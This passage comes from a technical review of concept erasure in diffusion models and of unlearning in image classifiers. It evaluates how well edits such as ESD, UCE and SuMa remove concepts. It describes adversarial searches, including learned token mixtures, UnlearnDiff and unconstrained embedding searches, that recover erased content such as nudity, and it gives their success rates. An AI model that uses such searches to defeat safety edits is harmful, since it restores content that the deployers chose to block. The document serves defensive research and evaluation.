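The $v_i$ are the embeddings of existing tokens, and $g$ is a small network that maps each embedding to its weight. The search adjusts $g$ instead of changing $v_{\text{att}}$ directly, and minimises the same loss as before. The original model generated the pictures of the target, 100 for each concept.

Non-negative weights keep the result readable, because each word can only add to the mixture. With negative weights, the search could produce a church by subtracting one unrelated word from another. The network computes each word's weight from its embedding alone, so words with similar embeddings tend to get similar weights, and the largest weights tend to fall on groups of related words.

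One vector gives one way of reaching the concept. To find others, Chen and colleagues remove the first vector from the whole vocabulary and search again:

$$v_{i,2}=v_{i,1}-\frac{v_{\text{att},1}\,v_{\text{att},1}^{\top}}{\|v_{\text{att},1}\|^2}\;v_{i,1}.$$

Here $v_{i,1}$ is the original embedding of token $i$. The fraction gives the part of it that points along the first learned vector, and the subtraction removes that part. Any mixture of the new embeddings is orthogonal to the first vector, so the second search must find a different direction. Repeating the procedure gives a set of mutually orthogonal directions.

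The main recovery test uses five directions and counts a success if any of them produces the target. For churches, it covers 900 combinations of prompt and starting noise, all of which had produced a church in the original model. The learned tokens brought churches back in 91.33% of cases for ESD, compared with 82.00% for the unconstrained search. For UCE, the rates were 82.67% and 81.89%, respectively.

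This doesn't mean that words work better than free vectors, because every mixture of words is also a vector that the unconstrained search could have found. The five directions also produce five pictures per case, while the unconstrained search produces one. In a separate test on ESD and nudity, the extra attempts raised the average success rate from 61.7% with the first direction alone to 78.0% with the first five together. The advantage of the constraint is that a person can read the result.

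### The words that came up

To read the directions, Chen and colleagues take the fifty tokens with the largest weights in each direction, reduce them to their base forms and plot the most frequent ones as a word cloud. In an ESD model that showed a garbage truck for only 4% of ordinary prompts, the prominent words included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". These learned tokens raised the rate to 31.33%, so readable words do not guarantee that the concept will reliably return.

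For churches, the words from ESD and UCE models were mostly religious names and places, such as "mary" and "abbey". They also included "kirk", the Scots word for a church. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original model learned "kirk" in training and the edits failed to remove it. In models edited with Forget-Me-Not or with SPM, a method that attaches small trainable adapters, "church" itself was still prominent. For Van Gogh, the words included "vincent" and "gogh", the painters "monet" and "munch", and "oats", which the paper connects with the subjects of Van Gogh's paintings.

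These words support different conclusions. "Kirk" means church, so it could be a synonym that the edit missed. "Landfill" is a place where one finds garbage trucks, and a vector that mixes it with "dumpster" and "bin" may produce a garbage truck by combining things found around it. One could test "kirk" by prompting the edited model with "a photo of a kirk" and counting how many images show a church.

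Even "kirk" is open to doubt, because it is also a surname familiar from *Star Trek*. A token's effect in a mixture may also differ from its usual meaning. Chefer and colleagues give the example of "link", one of the tokens that make up "bridge". On its own, it produces the video game character Link, but in the mixture it adds a solid connection between the bridge's two sides.

Chen and colleagues also used CLIP similarity to measure how close the learned tokens were to the target's name. They suggest that this could quantify how much of the concept remains in explicit form. The table lists these similarities beside the rates at which the models showed the target.

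| Edited model | Church: similarity | Ordinary prompts | Learned tokens | Van Gogh: similarity | Ordinary prompts | Learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.76 | 9.33% | 91.33% | 0.61 | 5.78% | 81.00% |
| UCE | 0.79 | 6.55% | 82.67% | 0.74 | 71.44% | 98.33% |
| SPM | 0.82 | 43.78% | 84.89% | 0.67 | 43.78% | 82.78% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.85 | 51.56% | 97.78% | 0.61 | 21.56% | 96.33% |

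Similarity roughly follows the rate for ordinary prompts, but it is a poor guide to what the model can still produce. ESD has the lowest similarity for churches but the second-highest recovery rate, so a learned token far from the word "church" can evidently recover the concept very well.

### Back to the original model

When Chen and colleagues fed the learned tokens to the original model, it drew churches in 84% to 93% of cases, depending on which edited model the tokens came from. The range for Van Gogh was nearly the same. They conclude that the edited models inherited these associations from the original rather than forming them during the edit.

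That is plausible, but the test can't distinguish an intact concept from a rebuilt one. Suppose the search found a vector that builds a church from towers, gables and religious words that the edit hadn't touched. The original model represents those things too, so the same vector would probably produce a church there as well. The search also fitted the vector to pictures the original model had generated, which already makes it more likely to work in that model.

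Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) found in *SuMa* that this test can fail for celebrities. In models they had edited with one particular training loss, learned tokens brought the celebrity back, but the same tokens did not work in the original model. Nguyen et al. suspect that textual inversion reconstructs the target from whatever the edited model retains about closely related concepts. For other kinds of concepts, their tokens did transfer.

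A UCE model responds to a text encoding $x$ as the original model would respond to $Ax$, where $A$ is the matrix that summarises the edit. If a token produces a church in both models, then $x$ and $Ax$ both lead the original denoiser to a church, so the search has probably found an input that the edit barely changes. The original model would respond quite differently to an input designed to cancel the edit, such as (11, 0) in the two-dimensional example.

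Tokens also transfer between edited models, but better from ESD to UCE than the reverse. Tokens learned on ESD brought churches back in 83.77% of cases on the UCE model, about as often as tokens learned on UCE itself. Tokens learned on UCE did so in only 42.44% of cases on ESD. ESD seems to block some ways of generating a church that still work in UCE, while most of those that still work in ESD also work in UCE.

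### How far the names can be trusted

The weights of the surviving concept are spread over many more tokens than the few dozen words that the word clouds suggest. Chen and colleagues scaled the weights so that their squares added up to one, then counted how many of the largest were needed to reach 90% of that total. For the first direction in ESD models, it took 547 tokens for churches, 668 for Van Gogh and 1,455 for nudity. Later directions were even more spread out, with the hundredth direction for nudity taking 2,062 tokens.

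They also tried keeping only the largest weights and setting the rest to zero. In their sample pictures for ESD and nudity, the concept emerged gradually as they kept more words, up to about 1,500, so the top few dozen were not enough to produce it. They showed this for only one concept, and churches might need fewer words because their weights are more concentrated.

Chefer and colleagues had dealt with this problem by adding a second loss,

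$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}=1-\cos\left(w^*,w_N^*\right),$$

where $w_N^*$ is the mixture of all $N$ tokens and $w^*$ the mixture of the top fifty alone. The loss pushes the two towards the same direction, so that the readable list comes to stand for the whole vector. When they left it out, the top fifty words no longer reliably represented what the search had learned. In a test with professions, the similarity between the original images and those made from the fifty words fell from 87.0 to 80.3. Chen and colleagues chose not to use this loss, because they found that later directions in particular work better without it. The price is that their word lists describe the vectors less faithfully.

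A list is not unique either. Token embeddings have 768 components, so by Carathéodory's theorem any non-negative mixture of thousands of words can be written with at most 768 of them, usually in many ways. The network $g$ produces one of these. Chefer and colleagues found that 72% to 80% of the top ten words stayed the same when they changed the training pictures and the starting point. Their procedure therefore gives stable results, though they were studying unedited models and using the extra loss. In Chen and colleagues' later searches, even the word labels are less exact, because "kirk" then refers to what is left of its embedding after several subtractions.

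The choice of vocabulary matters as well. By default, the search uses only the 5,000 tokens most similar to the target, out of more than 40,000. It is less surprising to find "dumpster" in a list for garbage trucks when the pool favours related words to begin with. This selection is also supplied information, because someone has to tell the search which concept to look for. The effect on recovery is large, as a test with ESD and nudity shows:

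| Tokens available to the search | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 43.33% |
| 500 | 81.67% |
| 5,000 (default) | 97.56% |
| 10,000 | 70.00% |
| All | 28.33% |

A search over the full vocabulary can use any mixture of the 5,000 tokens, so the drop to 28.33% reflects the difficulty of finding the right one. Fifty well-chosen words reach 43.33%, compared with 18.78% for ordinary prompts in the main experiment. A short list can reproduce part of the effect if the search can set new weights for its words.

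The pictures are the only other source of supplied information. To see how much the particular pictures mattered, Chen and colleagues split 100 of them into halves and learned 100 directions from each half. They measured the overlap between two sets of directions as the average share of a direction's squared length that lies within the space spanned by the other set. The overlap was 0.31 for different halves and 0.32 for repeated searches on the same half, so the choice of pictures made almost no difference. Random directions would give an overlap of 0.13.

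However, all the pictures showed the target, so we can't tell from this result what the model would do without them. Restricting the search to words limits what the pictures can contribute, since they can only affect which mixture of words is selected and can't set each of the 768 numbers freely. The selected mixture may still merely assemble a church from its parts. Running the same search with the same pictures on a model trained without churches could test this.

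### Projecting the directions out

If the learned directions carry the surviving concept, removing them should make it harder to recover. Chen and colleagues put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and change every token embedding in the vocabulary:

$$v_i'=v_i-V\left(V^{\top}V\right)^{-1}V^{\top}v_i .$$

This is the same subtraction as before, applied to all the directions at once. It changes only the token embedding table, leaving the denoiser and the rest of the text encoder unchanged.

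Suppose embeddings have three components, and the search has learned the mixture 0.6 × "kirk" + 0.8 × "abbey", which gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). This direction has length one, so we project it out of each word by multiplying it by its inner product with the word and subtracting the result from the word. For "kirk", the inner product is 0.6.

| Word | Embedding before | Embedding after |
|---|---|---|
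| kirk | (1, 0, 0) | (0.64, −0.48, 0) |
| abbey | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.48, 0.36, 0) |
| bridge | (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.144, −0.108, 0.9) |

Mixing "kirk" and "abbey" with the old weights now gives exactly zero, and no other mixture of the new embeddings can point in the removed direction. The individual words survive in part, with "kirk" keeping a length of 0.8. This may be why a UCE model could still draw blue butterflies and bright stars after twenty Van Gogh directions were removed from it, although "blue" and "star" had been prominent in the learned tokens.

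For churches erased with UCE, removing twenty directions lowered the recovery rate from 82.67% to 5.22%, even with a new search of the same kind. Results for the other models varied considerably. Chen and colleagues also applied the projection to the original model for comparison.

| Model | Churches, learned tokens | After removing 20 directions | After removing 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
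| Original | 100% | 78.33% | 46.67% |
| ESD | 91.33% | not reported | 40.22% |
| SPM | 84.89% | not reported | 23.78% |
| UCE | 82.67% | 5.22% | 3.22% |

Removing 20 directions makes only a modest difference to the original model but nearly eliminates recovery from the UCE model. This suggests that UCE had already closed most of the routes this search can find, and that the remaining ones were concentrated in a few directions. ESD stops ordinary prompts from producing churches almost as well as UCE does, but after 100 directions are removed, its recovery rate is close to that of the unedited model.

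Despite the 5.22% result, the UCE model can still draw churches after the projection. Another method, UnlearnDiff, searches for strings of existing tokens, optimising a new string for each prompt and starting noise. It brought churches back in 61.67% of cases before the projection and 39.78% afterwards. The projection works best against the kind of search that produced its directions.

The nudity results for ESD show the same pattern more strongly, with 100 directions removed:

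| Probe of the ESD model | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 18.11% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiff | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| Learned tokens made of words | 97.56% | 42.33% |
| Unconstrained embedding search | 85.11% | 75.67% |

An unconstrained search can choose a vector that isn't a mixture of the altered words. Chen and colleagues therefore projected its result too, so that no part of it lay in the removed directions. The search still succeeded in about three quarters of cases. Removing 230 directions reduced this to 65.78%, removing 270 to 37.44%, and removing 390, more than half of the 768 dimensions, to 8.89%. The score for how well images matched harmless captions also fell, from 30.13 without projection to 29.58 at 100 directions and 24.72 at 350, so some of the drop in recovery may be general damage to the model. Removing the same number of random directions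 would show how much.

Non-linear structure could well contribute to what remains of the concept after the projection. The text encoder is not linear, so two quite different token embeddings can produce similar text encodings, and a concept may be reachable through a vector with no component in the removed directions. But Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the remainder to non-linearity alone. They list three other possible causes: linear directions that the search hadn't found, the optimisation of the new attack, and mistakes by the detector.

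The paper's repeated searches suggest that a single search may well miss some directions. Two independent sets of 100 directions shared an average of about 31% of their squared length, so removing one set leaves about 69% of the other untouched, and a new search still has many linear directions to choose from. The overlap is well above the 13% expected of random directions, which is the paper's evidence that the residue is reproducible. But word embeddings are probably not spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, so searches for two different concepts might also overlap by more than 13%. Comparing the directions found for "church" with those found for "garbage truck" would be a stricter test than comparing them with random directions.

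The projection also affects neighbouring concepts. When Chen and colleagues removed twenty Van Gogh directions from an ESD model, the match between prompt and image fell by 0.801 points for Van Gogh, 0.492 for Monet and 0.435 for Picasso, but rose by 0.415 for Cézanne. With fifty directions, the drop was 1.193 for Van Gogh and 0.385 for Monet. The match hardly changed for prompts about paintings in general. The directions are evidently more closely related to Van Gogh than to the other painters, but not specific to him.

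### Mapping the concept onto a neighbour

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar view of concepts as subspaces using a different method. They began with Concept Ablation, which trains a model to treat the target like a more general term, for example "grumpy cat" like "cat". They learned several embeddings for the same concept in the original model and erased one. The others, which all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the erased one, stopped working too. A new search in the edited model still found an embedding that brought the concept back, but its similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

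They concluded that one embedding doesn't cover a concept, and that an edit affects only vectors sufficiently similar to the one it erases. To find out how many embeddings were needed, they alternated between erasing and searching. Embeddings found after the first three had an average similarity above 0.6 with the space spanned by those three. They then used the final stage of STEREO to erase the collected embeddings together. An unconstrained search still succeeded in 85.32% of cases after two embeddings were erased, but in only 3.21% after three. The averages cover only five concepts, so three may not be enough in general.

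STEREO used three embeddings, while Chen and colleagues removed hundreds of directions. They worked on different concepts and also used different methods. STEREO fine-tunes the model, which also changes its response to similar vectors, whereas a projection deletes exact directions and leaves the response to every other vector unchanged. The number of directions needed therefore depends on the method of removal as well as on the concept.

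Their own method, SuMa, builds a target subspace from the learned embeddings and a reference subspace from embeddings saved early in each search. At that stage, the search for a grumpy cat has found something like an ordinary cat. SuMa works with the keys and values that the cross-attention layers compute from these embeddings. For each layer it minimises

$$L_{\text{proj}}=\sum_j\left\|k_j-P_Vk_j\right\|_2^2,\qquad P_V=V\left(V^{\top}V\right)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

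where $k_j$ is the key or value for the $j$-th target embedding, and the columns of $V$ are those for the reference embeddings. The projection formula is the same as before, but SuMa uses it in the opposite way. Chen and colleagues keep the part of a vector that lies outside the target subspace, whereas SuMa moves the target's output into the subspace of a neighbour. If the output is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the reference direction is (1, 0, 0), the aim is to change the output to something like (0.6, 0, 0) instead of deleting it. A second term keeps the reference outputs in place, and SuMa adds the loss of Concept Ablation.

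Nguyen and colleagues tested the result with a new unconstrained search, using pictures that were not used in the erasure. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The figures are for models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Model | Garbage truck recovered | FID | Van Gogh recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 17.04 | 86% | 17.04 |
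| Concept Ablation | 69% | 19.08 | 79% | 18.02 |
| STEREO | 2% | 27.22 | 0% | 28.04 |
| SuMa | 3% | 17.94 | 5% | 17.18 |

SuMa resists the search almost as well as STEREO and does far less damage to other images. It needs both the subspace loss and Concept Ablation. With the subspace loss alone, the search recovered garbage trucks in 29% of cases and Van Gogh in 76%, and both rates were higher with Concept Ablation alone. SuMa also needs a suitable neighbour to map the concept onto. Characters such as R2D2 were harder to erase, with an average recovery rate of 17% and an FID of 22.34. For nudity, even the early embeddings showed the concept, so there was no such neighbour.

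In the published examples, SuMa replaces garbage trucks with semi-trailer trucks, which have many of the same parts. A classifier counts this as a successful erasure, although the model still has much of the visual knowledge needed to draw a garbage truck. SuMa trains only the cross-attention layers, leaving the rest of the denoiser unchanged. A search over token embeddings can reach the unchanged layers only through the keys and values that SuMa has altered, so a failed search reveals little about what those layers still encode.

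## Detecting the concept in hidden activations

A search over inputs can fail even when the model's layers still encode the concept. A more direct approach is to record the layers' activations and check whether they still distinguish the target from other concepts. Researchers have done this mostly with image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. Removing a class from a classifier is called machine unlearning, and the labels make it easy to measure how much of the class remains.

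### What a linear probe can establish

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the hidden activations of a network whose own weights stay frozen. If $h$ is the activation vector that a picture produces at some layer, the probe computes one score per class,

$$s=Bh+b,$$

and chooses the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only $B$ and $b$, using pictures with their correct labels. The probe can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so it succeeds only if the network has already arranged the activations in a way that such boundaries can separate. The labels are supplied information, and the pictures are too, since a photograph of an aeroplane contains everything one needs to recognise an aeroplane. The network contributes the arrangement.

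A probe that detects a concept shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose activations have two components and the network's final layer uses only the first. If the second is 1 for aeroplanes and 0 for everything else, a probe can identify every aeroplane, although that component has no effect on the network's output. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves more generally that an unlearned network can give the same outputs as one trained without the erased class, while a linear function of its activations still differs for pictures of that class.

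A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a concept is gone either, because a network can encode a class in a form that no flat boundary separates. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained decoders that recovered unlearned content from the hidden states of language models, even where linear probes had suggested it was forgotten.

### Image classifiers after unlearning

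Yong and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods, all aimed at the aeroplane class, to ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained a probe on the last hidden layer of each resulting network, using pictures from all ten classes with their original labels. For comparison, they did the same with the original network and with one trained only on the other nine classes. The table covers four of the seven methods.

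| Network | How the method works | Forgotten class, own output | Forgotten class, probe | Other classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 98.65% | 98.20% | 98.11% |
| Retrained without the class | – | 0.00% | 45.14% | 98.26% |
| SCRUB | Trains the network to disagree with the original on the class | 0.00% | 46.02% | 98.08% |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 0.00% | 54.18% | 23.91% |
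| SSD | Dampens weights that matter for the class | 0.00% | 70.24% | 97.37% |
| POUR-P | Projects the last hidden layer | 0.00% | 83.38% | 98.10% |

The probe shows differences between the four methods, although all four appear equally effective on the forgotten class when judged by the networks' outputs. After POUR-P, the probe recognised most aeroplanes, while after SCRUB it did hardly better than on the retrained network. Its accuracy on aeroplanes was also fairly low after UNSIR, but it failed on the other classes too, so UNSIR had damaged the network in general. The same ambiguity arose with gradient ascent, which resisted textual inversion but also harmed unrelated concepts.

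Yong and colleagues treat the probe as a sanity check and rely more on a measure called centred kernel alignment:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^{2}}}.$$

$K_{ij}$ is the inner product of one network's activations for pictures $i$ and $j$, which measures how similarly the network responds to them. $L_{ij}$ is the same for a second network, and CKA measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. On aeroplanes, retrained networks averaged 0.800 against each other, while POUR-P scored 0.627 against them and SCRUB scored 0.517, the reverse of the probe's ranking. A network can evidently lose the boundary around a class without coming to resemble a network that never learned it. How much of a class remains therefore depends on the measure used, even when every picture has a label.

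### A class the network never learned

The retrained network's 45.14% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It was never trained on a picture labelled as an aeroplane, although both it and the original started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Features that help to tell ships from birds and lorries may well separate aeroplanes too, once the probe finds the right combination of them.

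Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found still higher probe accuracy on the forgotten classes in retrained networks. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in one experiment removed ten CIFAR-100 classes that make up two broader categories. Random-label unlearning trains the network on wrong labels for the forgotten class, SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for that class, and NegGrad+ raises the error on the class while training on the rest.

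| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02% | 75.00% | 75.90% |
| Retrained without them | 77.35% | 85.20% | 60.94% |
| SalUn | 92.57% | 77.80% | 72.66% |
| Random labels | 92.49% | 79.00% | 72.08% |
| UNSIR | 85.29% | 73.60% | 67.64% |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | 72.40% | 66.92% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09% | 67.20% | 62.32% |

After one class was removed, none of these methods left more than 3.8% accuracy on it in the network's own output. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB and NegGrad+ have lower probe scores than a network retrained without the class, although the probe scores alone would suggest that all the methods failed. On CIFAR-100, even the original network scores below the retrained one in the single-class test. The probe therefore can't distinguish a network that learned the class from one that didn't, so this test can't show whether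 the class survived unlearning.

Gao and colleagues attribute the high baseline to transferable features, normally one of the main advantages of deep networks. The scoring method may also raise it. Accuracy on the forgotten class measures how many of its pictures the probe recognises, but not how many other pictures the probe wrongly assigns to it. For the retrained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the nine other classes was 94.74% with the network's own output and 90.49% with the probe, so some of the probe's success on the forgotten class may come from assigning other pictures to it.

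The test is more informative when related classes are removed together. With ten classes removed, the original and retrained networks differ by 15 points, and all five methods in the table fall between them. The gap is probably this large because the retrained network has fewer classes closely related to the forgotten ones from which to build a boundary. Erasure is closely similar, since a model that has lost churches but kept cathedrals and chapels still has most of what it needs to recognise a church.

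The two studies report retrained baselines of 45% and 77% for the same network type and image set. The lower figure is from Yong and colleagues, whose network's CIFAR-100 weights should have made aeroplanes easier to decode, so the difference more likely comes from how each study trained and scored its probe. A baseline is therefore useful only for networks measured with the same probe. Compared this way, SCRUB scores within three points of the retrained network on CIFAR-10 in both studies.

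### The final layer and the layers before it

If the activations still separate the forgotten class, something later in the network must stop it from appearing in the output. Gao and colleagues locate the change mainly in the weights of the final classifier. In a well-trained network, the weight vector for each class points in nearly the same direction as the average activation for that class. After unlearning, this still held for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's weight vector no longer matched its average activation. For gradient ascent, they prove under idealised assumptions, including that the average activations stay fixed, that the best solution turns the vector around:

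$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average activation for the forgotten class $k$, and $w_k$ is the new weight vector for that class. Activations for pictures of the class now point directly away from $w_k$. They still contain the information needed to identify the class, and only the last step misclassifies them.

They tested the idea by changing only the final layer. On CIFAR-10, seven methods restricted to that layer reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.01% or less, while accuracy on the other classes stayed between 93.08% and 94.48%, close to the original network's 93.98%. The hidden activations were identical to the original network's, so this is a pure case of avoidance, like editing the text encoder and leaving the denoiser unchanged.

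Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy that ties each class's weight vector to its average activation, so that a method can no longer hide the class by turning the vector away. With UNSIR, this reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.16%, far below the retrained network's 77.35%, although the network's own output still identified the class in 12.91% of cases. The method therefore removes more than the network learned from the class's training images. This could be seen as thorough erasure, or as damage to general features that a network never trained on the class would also have.

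A probe leaves open whether the network could use what it finds. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to settle this by putting information back. They worked with a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNette, a set of ten larger-format classes. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, gave them features specific to one class. For each picture, they changed these features in the unlearned network:

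$$\hat h_j=h_j^{\text{unl}}+\alpha\left(h_j^{\text{orig}}-h_j^{\text{unl}}\right).$$

The superscripts mark the values of feature $j$ in the unlearned and original networks. With $\alpha=1$, the result equals the original value, but the experiments used $\alpha=10$. If a feature had the value 1.0 in the original network and 0.2 after unlearning, the test sets it to 8.2. The test therefore supplies a large amount of information from the original network and exaggerates it.

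Judged by output alone, most of the twelve methods had erased "bird" completely, yet several of the resulting models recognised nearly every bird after the insertion. A pretrained network fine-tuned only on the other nine classes also recognised 95.70% to 99.60% of birds after the same insertion, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining. Such features may contribute, but fine-tuning had not trained this network to connect any feature with the label "bird". The exaggerated values may also have lowered the scores of the nine trained classes until "bird" scored highest. Inserting random features at the same strength would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a control.

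One method, EU-K, resets some layers and stayed at 0% in every test, which Jang and colleagues count as deletion. But if the reset layers are those that turn features into labels, they would not respond to the inserted features even if earlier layers still represented birds well. Jang and colleagues also warn that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights, so finding a readable feature doesn't prove that a network has learned the concept.

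### Text encodings and activations in a diffusion model

Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) provide the closest counterpart for diffusion models in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. They asked whether a concept is easier to detect in the text encoding or in the output of cross-attention, using the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 rather than an edited model.

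For each target, the researchers wrote six short prompts such as "Van Gogh", "painting by Van Gogh" and "style of Van Gogh". From these they collected two sets of vectors: the text encodings, and the cross-attention outputs during sampling, which they averaged over the image. They used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in each set and kept enough to cover 95% of the variation. Using only those directions, they then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the six prompts from matching prompts for nine other painters. They tested the classifier on new, more natural prompts for the target and measured recall, the share it assigned to the target.

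| Directions taken from | Vectors used | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encodings | 6 | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.120 |
| Cross-attention activations | 6 | 0.580 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.643 |
| Cross-attention activations | 600 | 0.588 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.658 |

Activations give more than five times the recall, and the second row shows that this isn't because sampling produces more vectors from the same prompts. But recall doesn't measure false alarms. A classifier that assigned every prompt to Van Gogh would score 1.0, and the paper doesn't report how often the two classifiers misclassified prompts for other painters.

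The low figure also doesn't mean that the text encoding lacks the information. The denoiser learns about the prompt only through the text encoding, so its activations can't contain more about the prompt than the encoding does. They can only make that information easier to read. Six short phrases probably resemble each other more than they resemble a long natural prompt, but the denoiser has to turn both the phrases and the long prompt into similar brushstrokes.

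For edits, this suggests that a direction found only in text space may miss many phrasings of the same request. UCE changes an output only to the extent that the prompt's encoding resembles the erased one, so it can leave the output almost unchanged when the resemblance is weak. This limitation applies less directly to the learned tokens of Chen and colleagues, which are mixtures of word embeddings but were selected by their effect on the denoiser.

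Moon and colleagues used the activation directions for an edit of their own, Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE). In each layer, let $P_F$ project onto the directions for the target and $P_R$ onto those for concepts to be retained. CASE replaces the key and value matrices by

$$W_K'=EW_K,\qquad W_V'=EW_V,\qquad E=I-P_F\left(I-P_R\right).$$

Taking the directions from text encodings instead raised the share of images showing the target from 13.9% to 39.2%, with almost no change for the retained concepts. This supports the probing result, but a comparison with UCE complicates it. On the same kind of natural prompts, the UCE models showed the erased celebrities in 0.2% of images and the CASE models in 10.2%, though UCE did more harm to images of other celebrities. For painters, CASE was better on both measures. Text-based edits can therefore suppress a concept across many phrasings, but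 they often do more harm to neighbouring concepts.

UCE amounts to applying one matrix $A$ to the text encoding, the same for every layer, so a single altered encoding can cancel the whole edit. In CASE, $E$ acts after the key and value matrices and differs between layers, so in general no single encoding can cancel the edit in every layer. But $E$ may shrink the target's directions without deleting them. For example, if the target's direction is (1, 0) and the retained one is (0.6, 0.8), $E$ leaves the second unchanged and shrinks the first to (0.36, 0). $E$ removes a direction completely only if some combination of the target's directions is orthogonal to everything retained.

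For nudity, CASE had no concepts to retain, so it deleted the directions outright. A learned token embedding still brought nudity back in 23.2% of cases, compared with 51.4% for UCE. Either the measured directions did not cover the concept, or the rest of the denoiser could rebuild it.

### Comparing features before and after an edit

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, do measure activations in edited models. They use a sparse autoencoder to compare the features that are active before and after the edit, in one cross-attention block that they associate with the target. Their Feature Overlap score is

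$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}.$$

For prompts that contain the concept, $r_c$ is the share of the 20 most active features that remain in the top 20 after the edit, and $r_{\neg c}$ is the same share for prompts without it. If 2 of the 20 features remain for church prompts and 18 remain for the others, the score is 0.9. The Feature Activation Correlation (FAC) score uses the same formula, with cosine similarities between average feature activations in place of the two shares, so it also reflects features that weaken but stay in the top 20.

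Both scores run from 0 to 1, but 0.5 is ambiguous because it can result from an edit that changes nothing, where $r_c=r_{\neg c}=1$, or from one that replaces every feature for every prompt. The comparison covers SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four sampling steps. ConceptPrune switches off neurons linked to the concept, and Xiahou and colleagues propose ConceptACP. The columns headed "absent" give the share of four-step images in which a classifier no longer detected the target.

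| Method | Church: FO | FAC | Absent | Van Gogh: FO | FAC | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.75 | 0.60 | 3.6% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.1% |
| UCE | 0.53 | 0.51 | 7.2% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 52.6% |
| ConceptPrune | 0.70 | 0.58 | 21.6% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 66.1% |
| ConceptACP | 0.95 | 0.98 | 70.4% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 62.5% |

The scores and the images agree poorly. An FO of 0.75 means that $r_c$ is 0.5 lower than $r_{\neg c}$, so ESD must have displaced at least ten of the top twenty features for church prompts. Yet the edited model still drew churches in 96.4% of images. A model can evidently still generate a concept after a large change in the features expected to carry it. Conversely, ConceptPrune has a much lower FO for Van Gogh than ConceptACP but removed his style slightly more often, although ConceptACP was clearly ahead with one sampling step.

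ConceptACP's high scores also result partly from how it trains the model. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find the target's features, reverses their activations, and trains the block to reproduce the result. The scores measure features of the same kind in the block linked to the target, so they mainly confirm that the training achieved its aim. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may favour methods based on sparse autoencoders. The scores also don't cover the other blocks, or any information that the edit moved into features outside the top twenty.

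### Probing an edited diffusion model

Linear probes have provided very little direct evidence about edited diffusion models. Moon and colleagues probe an unedited model, and Xiahou and colleagues compare features without training a classifier to find the concept. Results for image classifiers make it plausible that editing one part of a diffusion model leaves decodable information elsewhere, but the experiment is not easy to adapt to diffusion models.

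After an ESD or UCE edit, the denoiser still receives different vectors for "church" and "castle", so a probe that separates its activations for the two prompts may only be detecting which word is in the prompt. Carefully paired prompts remove other clues, but the two words still differ. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), for example, swaps only the concept, such as a cat for a dog, while keeping the scene, framing and syntax the same, and tests on types of scene that it did not use to find the features.

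One could instead feed the denoiser noisy photographs of churches and castles without a prompt, which would be closer to the classifier experiments. The probe would need a baseline, because a denoiser trained without churches might also separate the two kinds of photograph. A small model, like the digit models of Pham, Marshall and colleagues, would be enough for a first test.

Even if a classifier clearly beats that baseline, the result shows only that the activations are enough to recognize a concept, such as a church, that is already in the picture. They may not be enough for a diffusion model to generate a church from noise. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and observing the picture, for instance by adding the concept's features back into the denoiser.

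## Adding the concept's features back into the denoiser

Before researchers can add a concept's features back, they have to find them in the denoiser's activations. The individual components of an activation vector are hard to interpret because each can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder breaks the vector down into features that are usually easier to interpret. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues use such features to build a "cat" direction from the original model, then add it to a model edited to erase cats. They call this method SAE-Audit.

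### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, which *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent far more concepts than its activations have components if each concept has its own direction and only a few are present at once. An activation vector is then roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present.

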